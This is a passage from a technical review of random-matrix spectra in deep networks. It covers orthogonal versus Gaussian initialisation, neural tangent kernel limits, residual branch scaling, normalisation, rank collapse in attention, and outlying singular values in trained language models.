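They also measured how training speed depends on depth L, using orthogonal tanh networks with a small fixed signal variance (q* = 0.025). The best learning rate fell like 1/L, and the number of steps to reach 25 per cent accuracy grew like √L. At a fixed depth of 200, a smaller q* allowed a larger learning rate and so faster training. Training time also increased with the largest singular value of the Jacobian.

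The √L law describes the start of learning, because 25 per cent accuracy is an early milestone when guessing gives 10 per cent. The depth is also extreme for a plain network. Pennington and colleagues acknowledged that replacing Gaussian weights with orthogonal ones had given mixed results in more ordinary nonlinear networks. Their table of conditions suggests a reason: orthogonal weights help much only if the activation function is nearly linear at the start, which ReLU never is.

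### Very wide networks

Huang, Du and Xu (2020), in *On the Neural Tangent Kernel of Deep Networks with Orthogonal Initialization*, proved that the advantage of orthogonal initialisation disappears when the learning rate is small and the width goes to infinity at a fixed depth. The neural tangent kernel of two inputs x and x′ is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output at x and at x′ with respect to all the weights. It measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output at x. In an infinitely wide network with Gaussian weights, the kernel is the same for every draw of the weights and doesn't change during training, so it determines how the network learns.

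Huang and colleagues showed that orthogonal weights give the same limiting kernel. It follows from a recursion over the layers:

Kₗ = g² × average of φ′(u)φ′(u′) × Kₗ₋₁ + Σₗ.

Here Σₗ is the covariance between the signals of x and x′ in layer l, and u and u′ are Gaussian variables with the previous layer's covariances. The recursion contains the gain, the activation function φ and, through Σₗ, the variance of the biases. It depends on the weights' singular values only through their mean square, g².

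This is compatible with the results on dynamical isometry, because the kernel involves a fixed number of inputs and outputs, while the spectrum of the Jacobian covers all n directions. A Gaussian product shrinks most singular directions, but an ordinary input is spread over all of them, so its length and its angle to another input hardly change when n is much larger than L. In linear networks, the number of effective directions, n/(L + 1), grows without limit as the width grows at fixed depth, and eventually exceeds the number needed to fit the data.

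Huang and colleagues confirmed the prediction by training tanh networks with 5 layers of width 800 on CIFAR-10 and ReLU networks with 9 layers of width 1600 on MNIST, both with small learning rates. In both cases, Gaussian and orthogonal initial weights produced closely matching loss and accuracy curves.

They then tested networks outside this regime, using the nearly linear tanh setting of Pennington and colleagues with 50 to 200 layers and widths of 400 to 1600. Orthogonal networks reached 25 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in fewer steps, and the gap grew with learning rate and depth. In a typical case, with 100 layers of width 400 and a learning rate of 0.01, the orthogonal networks also ended with higher test accuracy. The theorem therefore has little bearing on networks whose depth is a sizeable fraction of their width, or whose weights move far from their starting values during training.

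### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) compares several starting rules in narrow networks, where depth should matter most. The networks had 32 or 96 layers of width 64 and trained on MNIST for two epochs (passes through the training data), without normalisation or skip connections. Caesar used a pilot run to choose the learning rate for each rule from three values, then trained 100 networks at that rate. The table shows test accuracy and the number of steps to reach 85 per cent training accuracy. The critical rows use a depth-dependent point with χ = 1 and a first layer scaled so that the signal starts at its steady size.

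| Activation and weights | Accuracy, 32 layers | Steps, 32 layers | Accuracy, 96 layers | Steps, 96 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, PyTorch's default gain | 11.4% | never | 11.4% | never |
| tanh, Gaussian, g = 1 | 94.4% | 257 | 71.3% | 690 (10 networks) |
| tanh, Gaussian, critical | 95.1% | 164 | 89.3% | 504 (88 networks) |
| tanh, orthogonal, g = 1 | 95.4% | 168 | 94.3% | 197 |
| tanh, orthogonal, critical | 95.8% | 96 | 95.5% | 112 |
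| ReLU, Gaussian, He's gain | 91.0% | 573 | 49.1% | never |

Where not all of the 100 networks reached 85 per cent, the number in brackets shows how many did. A network can reach 11.4 per cent accuracy by giving the same answer for every image.

At 32 layers, all the tanh networks with a sensible gain reached about the same accuracy, and orthogonal weights mainly sped up training. At 96 layers, switching from Gaussian to orthogonal weights at g = 1 raised accuracy by 23 percentage points, while keeping Gaussian weights and moving to the better critical point raised it by 18. The scale of the weights and biases therefore accounts for much of the failure at g = 1, but the orthogonal networks still trained faster and more reliably with the scale corrected.

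Caesar's explanation extends the argument about typical lengths to the distance between two inputs. In a tanh network with a bias variance of 0.05 and χ = 1, the logarithm of the squared distance changes randomly at each layer, by an average of about −1.68/n for Gaussian weights and −0.51/n for orthogonal ones. Over 96 layers of width n = 64, the typical squared distance therefore falls to 0.08 of its starting value with Gaussian weights and to about 0.47 with orthogonal ones. Orthogonal matrices preserve every length, so only the activation function adds randomness. The squared length of a gradient passing backwards follows the same distribution.

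A slightly larger gain compensates for the shrinkage. In a tanh network of width 64 with Gaussian weights and no biases, the typical distance stays constant at g² = 1.31 rather than at g² = 1. The best values Caesar found on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, lay on either side of 1.31. But adding the finite-width correction to an already good critical point raised MNIST accuracy at 96 layers from 89.3 to 90.3 per cent, which is within the statistical error.

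At width 32 and depth 96, all the Gaussian tanh networks did badly, reaching 31 per cent at g = 1 and at most 68 per cent with the better rules. These tests cover only fully connected networks on two small data sets, so they show what happens when depth exceeds width but not how often that matters in practice.

Two theoretical papers from 2026 give further reasons why orthogonal networks are stable. Researchers often describe finite networks by adding corrections in powers of 1/width to the infinite-width theory. Experiments by Day and colleagues had shown that these corrections level off with depth for orthogonal weights but not for independent weights. Guillen and Gerken (2026), in *Criticality and Saturation in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, derive the layer-by-layer recursions that explain this. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* shows that in deep orthogonal networks the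 spread of the Jacobian's spectrum shrinks at the same rate as its mean, which leaves the Jacobian better conditioned than with Gaussian weights.

Orthogonal starting weights also seem to make convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, easier to train. *Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality* (2025) compares He's Gaussian weights with shared orthogonal maps on CIFAR-10, at depths of 5 and 50 and learning rates of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. After 20 epochs, the orthogonal networks had trained effectively at all three rates, while the Gaussian networks were harder to train. Because the orthogonal networks also shared their maps, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the spectrum.

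### How soon training changes the spectrum

The starting spectrum can help only while training preserves it, or until the network has learned enough that it no longer matters. Pennington and colleagues tracked the singular values of the Jacobian in orthogonal tanh networks trained with stochastic gradient descent. Isometry at the start persisted for some time, and it lasted longer with a small but nonzero q* than in the networks that began closest to perfect isometry. This q* also gave the fastest learning and the highest test accuracy.

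Murray and colleagues' finding that moderately small biases train better than tiny ones fits this result, since q* shrinks with the bias variance along the critical curve. Caesar's possible explanation is a trade-off. Raising q* moves the signals onto the curved part of the activation function, and without that curvature the network could compute little beyond linear functions. But it also makes different inputs more alike as they pass through the layers. Caesar estimates that a network can tolerate a fixed total amount of this compression. For tanh, this gives q* = 0.31 at 32 layers and 0.14 at 96, falling like 1/√L at large depth L. With orthogonal weights, the wide-network formula gives a variance of about 6 for the squared singular values in both cases, so the spectra Caesar recommends are well short of isometry.

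Training can also destroy the orthogonality of the weights. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) reports tests on predictive coding networks, which adjust the activities of their units to reduce local prediction errors before updating the weights. Orthogonal weights worked less well than μPC, a rival way of scaling the network, probably because they lost their orthogonality during training. A penalty that keeps the weights close to orthogonal might help, but it would add another setting to tune.

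In very wide networks with small learning rates, the weights barely move during training. Huang and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 20 MNIST images for 32,768 steps and measured the relative change in the weights. As the width n grew, this change shrank like 1/√n in the first and last layers and like 1/n in the two layers between them, for both Gaussian and orthogonal initial weights. A network can therefore learn its training data while its weight matrices stay close to their random starting values, because many tiny weight changes add up to change its output.

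Small networks can leave the random pattern much sooner. Dees and colleagues trained 19 autoencoders on MNIST, with 2 to 20 units in the narrowest layer, and examined them after 0, 1, 4, 10, 50 and 300 epochs. Each time, they computed the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of the map that decodes the narrow layer into an image and encodes that image again. This matrix has one row and one column per unit in the narrow layer, so it has at most 20 eigenvalues.

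Before training, the eigenvalues had moduli no larger than about 0.005, and in the larger networks their angles were spread fairly evenly, as random-matrix theory predicts. After one epoch, the angles were no longer evenly spread in any network, and the median modulus was far from zero in networks whose narrow layers had few units. The median modulus was at least 0.5 in all 19 networks after 10 epochs and close to 1 after 50. The angles changed more slowly. After 10 epochs, more than 5 per cent of the eigenvalues were still negative in the networks whose narrow layers had the most units, but by the end of training almost all the angles were close to zero.

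Training moves the eigenvalues towards 1 because a perfect autoencoder would return every point of the narrow layer to itself, so its Jacobian there would be the identity. The trained networks only roughly approached this, with most eigenvalue moduli between 0.2 and 1.5. They started from PyTorch's default weights, whose eight-layer product shrinks almost every signal, yet training increased a typical eigenvalue more than a hundredfold within ten epochs. With eight layers, then, a starting spectrum concentrated near zero did not prevent learning. In Caesar's tests, the tanh networks with the same default gain never started to learn, but they had at least 32 layers.

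## How do residual connections, normalisation and attention change the starting spectrum?

A plain network loses most directions of its signal with depth because each layer replaces its input x with Wx. Most modern networks, including transformers, use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In the linear case, the layer then computes x + αWx, where α scales the branch Wx.

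### A disk centred at 1

If Wv = λv, then (I + αW)v = (1 + αλ)v. The residual layer I + αW therefore has the eigenvalues of W, scaled by α and shifted by 1, and they fill a disk of radius αg centred at 1. The disk's nearest point to zero is 1 − αg, so no eigenvalue lies near zero unless αg is close to or above 1. With g = 1 and α = 0.1, all the moduli lie between about 0.9 and 1.1. Even with α = g = 1, where the disk just touches zero, only about 0.5 per cent of the eigenvalues lie within 0.1 of zero.

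The singular values also gather around 1. For small α they depend mainly on the symmetric part of W, whose eigenvalues range from −√2 to √2 at g = 1. With α = 0.1, the singular values lie between about 0.86 and 1.14.

To follow a signal through L such layers, take the mean squared length of x + αWx. The cross term averages to zero because the weights have mean zero, which leaves (1 + α²g²)|x|². After L layers the squared length has grown on average by

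(1 + α²g²)ᴸ.

At α = g = 1, the growth factor is 2ᴸ, or about 10³⁰ for 100 layers. With α = 1/√L, it is (1 + g²/L)ᴸ, which tends to exp(g²) as L grows and stays below e ≈ 2.72 when g = 1. *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* (2023) uses α = 1/√L in a ReLU network with weights of variance 1/n. ReLU halves the mean square of the branch's input, so the growth factor there tends to √e ≈ 1.65.

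Scaling the branches also limits the spread of the singular values of the whole product. With a = α²g², the squared singular values s² of one residual layer have mean 1 + a, and counting matched pairs of weights gives s⁴ a mean of 1 + 4a + 2a². The variance of s² divided by its squared mean is therefore (2a + a²)/(1 + a)². These relative variances add over independent layers, as in plain networks.

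| 100 linear layers, g = 1, width 1000 | Mean squared growth | Relative variance of squared singular values | Effective directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, Wx | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| Residual, α = 1 | 10³⁰ | 75 | 13 |
| Residual, α = 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 337 |

An unscaled residual connection does little to even out the spectrum. With scaling α = 1/√L, the relative variance tends to 2 as the depth L grows, the same value as in a plain two-layer network.

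The eigenvalues of the product also stay away from zero. When α is at most 1, the eigenvalues of I + αW have a geometric mean modulus of 1, which follows from setting z = −1/α in the disk's potential, log|z|. The geometric mean for the whole product is therefore also 1, compared with e⁻⁵⁰ for 100 plain layers. For complex Gaussian weights and α = 1/√L, the eigenvalues of a very deep product fill a bean-shaped region around 1, with moduli between about 0.35 and 2.84.

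GPT-2 starts with this scaling. Each of its L blocks adds two branches to the residual stream, so the reproduction described earlier divides the weights that write into the stream by √(2L). This sets only the starting weights, and training can enlarge them. For looped transformers, which pass the signal through the same L layers N times, *Loop-μP* (2026) derives a branch multiplier proportional to 1/(N√L). Contributions from independent layers add like random steps, but a layer that runs N times can add nearly the same vector each time, so the multiplier has to shrink as 1/N rather than 1/√N.

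### Normalisation

Layer normalisation rescales the vector for each input to a fixed length, usually after subtracting the average of its entries. This stops the signal's length from growing or shrinking exponentially, but it can't undo uneven stretching. For a signal y with length |y|, the derivative of y/|y| multiplies every direction perpendicular to y by 1/|y| and removes the direction of y itself, so the ratios between the other singular values don't change. Adding layer normalisation to 100 plain Gaussian layers of width 1000 still leaves about 10 effective directions.

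Normalisation helps more in a residual network. Transformers often normalise the input of each branch but not the stream itself. If every branch then adds an independent vector of length 1, the squared length of the stream grows by 1 per layer instead of doubling, as *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out. Relative to the stream, the branch in layer l has a strength of about 1/√l, so later layers are automatically scaled down. The formula above then gives a relative variance of about 8 after 100 layers. However, a late layer has little influence, because it needs an output of length about √L to overwrite what the stream holds. The same paper describes a way to reduce this imbalance in length, which is to scale the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l. If the branch outputs shrink in proportion, the squared length after 100 layers is about 6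 instead of 101.

For each unit, batch normalisation subtracts the mean of its values over the batch and divides by their standard deviation. This prevents rank collapse, the state in which the outputs for different inputs line up until they become indistinguishable.

A wide linear layer and a batch of three inputs are enough to prove the point. Each unit has three values, one per input, and subtracting their mean leaves a point in a plane. Let s be the share of the total squared size, over all units, that lies along the less important of the two main directions in that plane. Near collapse, s is close to 0. A random layer gives each new unit a Gaussian point with the same two shares, on average. Without normalisation s would stay where it was, apart from random drift. Batch normalisation moves every unit's point to the same distance from the origin, and averaging over the angle gives a new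 share of

√s / (√s + √(1 − s)).

A share of 1 per cent becomes 9 per cent after one layer, 24 per cent after two and 36 per cent after three. Smaller shares grow by larger factors, so the collapsed state is unstable. Layer normalisation doesn't have this effect, because it rescales each input's vector separately, which doesn't change the angles between the vectors.

### Attention mixes the inputs

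Transformers can also collapse through attention. A transformer holds one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and attention replaces each vector with a weighted average of all T tokens' vectors, multiplied by a value matrix. The weights form a T by T matrix A, computed by applying softmax to the scores between queries and keys. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each row by its sum.

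Every row of the attention matrix A sums to 1, so the vector of ones is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. If the scores are independent with standard deviation 1, the other eigenvalues fill a disk around zero of radius about 1.31/√T, or 0.04 for 1000 tokens. All the eigenvalues but one therefore sit near zero, even though A has full rank. The exact zeros in the spectrum of a low-rank score matrix don't cause this, because softmax is nonlinear and generally restores the rank.

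Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, used random matrix theory and free probability to follow this gap through depth. In their model, a network of L attention layers without other parts computes

A_L ⋯ A₁ X₀ W₁ ⋯ W_L,

where X₀ holds the input tokens as its rows, the A matrices are random with positive entries and rows summing to 1, and the value matrices W have Gaussian entries of variance 1. The large variance compensates for the small singular values of A, which are of order 1/√T. It overcompensates for the singular value near 1. With 1000 tokens of dimension 1000, each layer multiplies the signal in that one direction by about 32 and leaves the typical size of the others at about 1. After two layers the largest singular value is about a thousand times a typical one, and all the tokens have nearly the same vector. The gradients explode as well, with a squared norm that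 grows at least like T^(L−1).

Their remedy is to subtract 1/T from every entry of A, which removes the eigenvalue at 1. The number of effective directions after a fixed number of layers then grows in proportion to T. But the remaining matrices still behave much like Gaussian ones. Nait Saada and colleagues show that the mean of the squared singular values can be held steady while their variance grows with depth, so the network remains far from dynamical isometry. In their experiments, the subtraction slowed the collapse with depth, even alongside layer normalisation and skip connections, but didn't stop it. Untrained encoders from the BERT family of language models also collapsed, with longer inputs and with more layers.

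The proof treated the attention scores as independent, but they are not, because all the scores in a row share a query. *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* (Hayase, Collins and Karakida, 2025) analyses the exact attention matrix for tokens that start out perpendicular to each other. It confirms that one singular value is near 1 and the rest are of order 1/√T. But the small singular values are distributed like those of a Gaussian matrix plus a product of two Gaussian matrices, rather than by the Marchenko–Pastur law. The largest of them is bigger than it would be if the scores were independent, so the gap between it and the singular value near 1 is narrower. Simulations at T = 1000 agreed with these results.

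The singular values of the attention matrix also depend on the size of the scores. When Hayase and colleagues raised the scores' standard deviation from 1 to 50, each token attended almost entirely to one other token, chosen at random. About 37 per cent of the singular values are then practically zero, because that share of tokens receives almost no attention.

### Scale and skip strength in transformers

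Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, calculated how much residual scaling helps against this alignment. They assumed that attention starts out uniform, with every entry of A equal to 1/T, and that the activation function is linear. Suppose the T tokens start perpendicular and equally long. Their formulas then give a correlation between two tokens after L blocks of

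(G − 1)/(G − 1 + T), with G = (1 + α²)ᴸ,

where α is the strength of the attention branch. For 1000 tokens and α = 1, the correlation is 0.51 after 10 blocks and 0.999 after 20. With α = 1/√L, G stays below e and the correlation below 0.002 at any depth.

Alignment between tokens hurts the training of the query and key matrices. If all the tokens have the same vector, every weighted average of them is that vector, so changing the attention weights has no effect and the gradients of the query and key matrices are zero. Noci and colleagues trained translation models of increasing depth and found that tokens started out more aligned in deeper models unless the residual branches were scaled down.

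Attention can also fail by being too concentrated. In *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) write the standard deviation of the attention scores as β√(ln T), where T is the number of tokens, and find a sharp transition as T goes to infinity. For uncorrelated tokens of standard length, the transition is at β = √2. Below it, attention is nearly uniform and the tokens collapse onto one direction. Above it, each token attends to a few others that the random weights happen to favour, whatever the input, and training becomes unstable. With 1024 tokens, the threshold is a standard deviation of about 3.7. Xavier weights give about 1, so a transformer initialised this way has nearly uniform attention and depends on its residual connections to counter the collapse.

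The minimum strength of the skip connections depends on the depth. Giorlandino and Goldt put the multiplier on the skip path rather than the branch, so a larger value corresponds to a smaller α here. Their theory, which includes layer normalisation and the feedforward blocks, gives this minimum for each depth. They tested it on a 60-layer BERT model trained on short children's stories, with two initialisations from each of the three regions. The models in the two collapsed regions failed to train, as predicted. This is better evidence for the theory than a matching spectrum, because it links a calculation made before training to whether training worked.

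### Orthogonal attention weights

Saratchandran and Lucey (2026), in *Conditioned Initialization for Attention*, changed the shape of the starting spectrum and not only its scale. They start each head's query and key matrices with perpendicular columns of length 1 and its value matrix as a rectangular identity, so that all the nonzero singular values are 1. They chose this by bounding the condition number of the Jacobian of the layer's output with respect to its own weights. The main term of the bound contains

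κ(V) × (κ(Q) + κ(K)),

the condition numbers of the three matrices, which is smallest when each equals 1.

| Image model | Accuracy on ImageNet, default | Accuracy, conditioned | Epochs to reach the default's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 80.3% | 81.5% | 211 instead of 300 |
| DeiT-B | 81.6% | 82.7% | 206 instead of 300 |
| Swin-B | 83.4% | 84.6% | 321 instead of 400 |
| XCiT-M | 82.6% | 83.5% | 318 instead of 400 |

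Scores consistently improve by about one percentage point, and training takes 20 to 30 per cent fewer epochs. On GLUE, a set of language tasks, a small BERT model's average score rose from 78.6 to 79.6. The condition number of the Jacobian also stayed lower throughout training in the models where it was tracked.

The explanation is weaker than the results. Taken literally, the bound is infinite, because it includes the condition number of softmax's derivative. That derivative always has a singular value of zero, since adding the same number to every score in a row doesn't change the output. The weights are also fairly well conditioned before the method is applied. A Gaussian matrix with 768 rows and 64 columns, the size for one head in a model of width 768, has a condition number of only about 1.8, so orthogonal weights reduce the term above from 6.6 to 2. The method also changes the scale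 of the weights, because it sets all the singular values to 1. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the default in the BERT test, the singular values of such a Gaussian matrix lie between 0.39 and 0.71. Saratchandran and Lucey call the bound an indirect proxy. On a small data set of pet photographs, their method raised accuracy from 26.7 to 47.7 per cent, but so did a rival method that imitates the weights of trained models, which suggests that good conditioning isn't the only way to get the benefit.

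### After training

Random matrices have predictable spectra, so departures from the prediction can show where a trained model has learned something. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) made this comparison for BERT, Pythia (a family of open models with published training checkpoints) and Meta's Llama-8B. The paper fitted the Marchenko–Pastur law to each weight matrix, using the matrix's measured variance, and looked for singular values outside the range the law predicts.

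Query, key and value matrices had large outlying singular values in all three models, while the attention output matrices stayed much closer to the random pattern. Surprisingly, some singular values in the feedforward blocks of BERT and Pythia were below the minimum the law predicts.

Such outliers can appear only in rectangular matrices. A square random matrix has singular values all the way down to zero, so nothing can fall below its range. A feedforward matrix with one dimension four times the other starts with singular values between 0.5 and 1.5 times their root mean square, so a value that training pushes below 0.5 times the initial root mean square is an outlier. Llama's key and value matrices, which are also rectangular, had small outliers too.

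Staats and colleagues tested whether the outliers carry information by comparing the singular vectors with the main directions in which the layer's inputs vary on real text. In one of BERT's feedforward matrices, the overlap exceeded 0.5 for outliers at both ends of the spectrum. The best overlap from random directions in 768 dimensions would be about 0.13. In Pythia, the singular vectors with large singular values began to align with the data within the first 1,000 training steps, while those with the smallest singular values began to align late in training.

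Their second test measures how removing singular values affects the model's predictions. For one type of matrix at a time, they sorted each matrix's singular values by size, split them into ten equal groups, set one group to zero in every block and rebuilt the matrices. They then measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity the most for every type of matrix. But in Pythia's feedforward matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing a tenth from the middle.

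The effect of removing small singular values depends on when they are removed. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning left final accuracy within the spread of five runs, but removing it afterwards reduced accuracy sharply. They think this explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether pruning small singular values is harmless. The version published at NeurIPS in 2025, *Small Singular Values Matter*, reports that after fine-tuning the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten.
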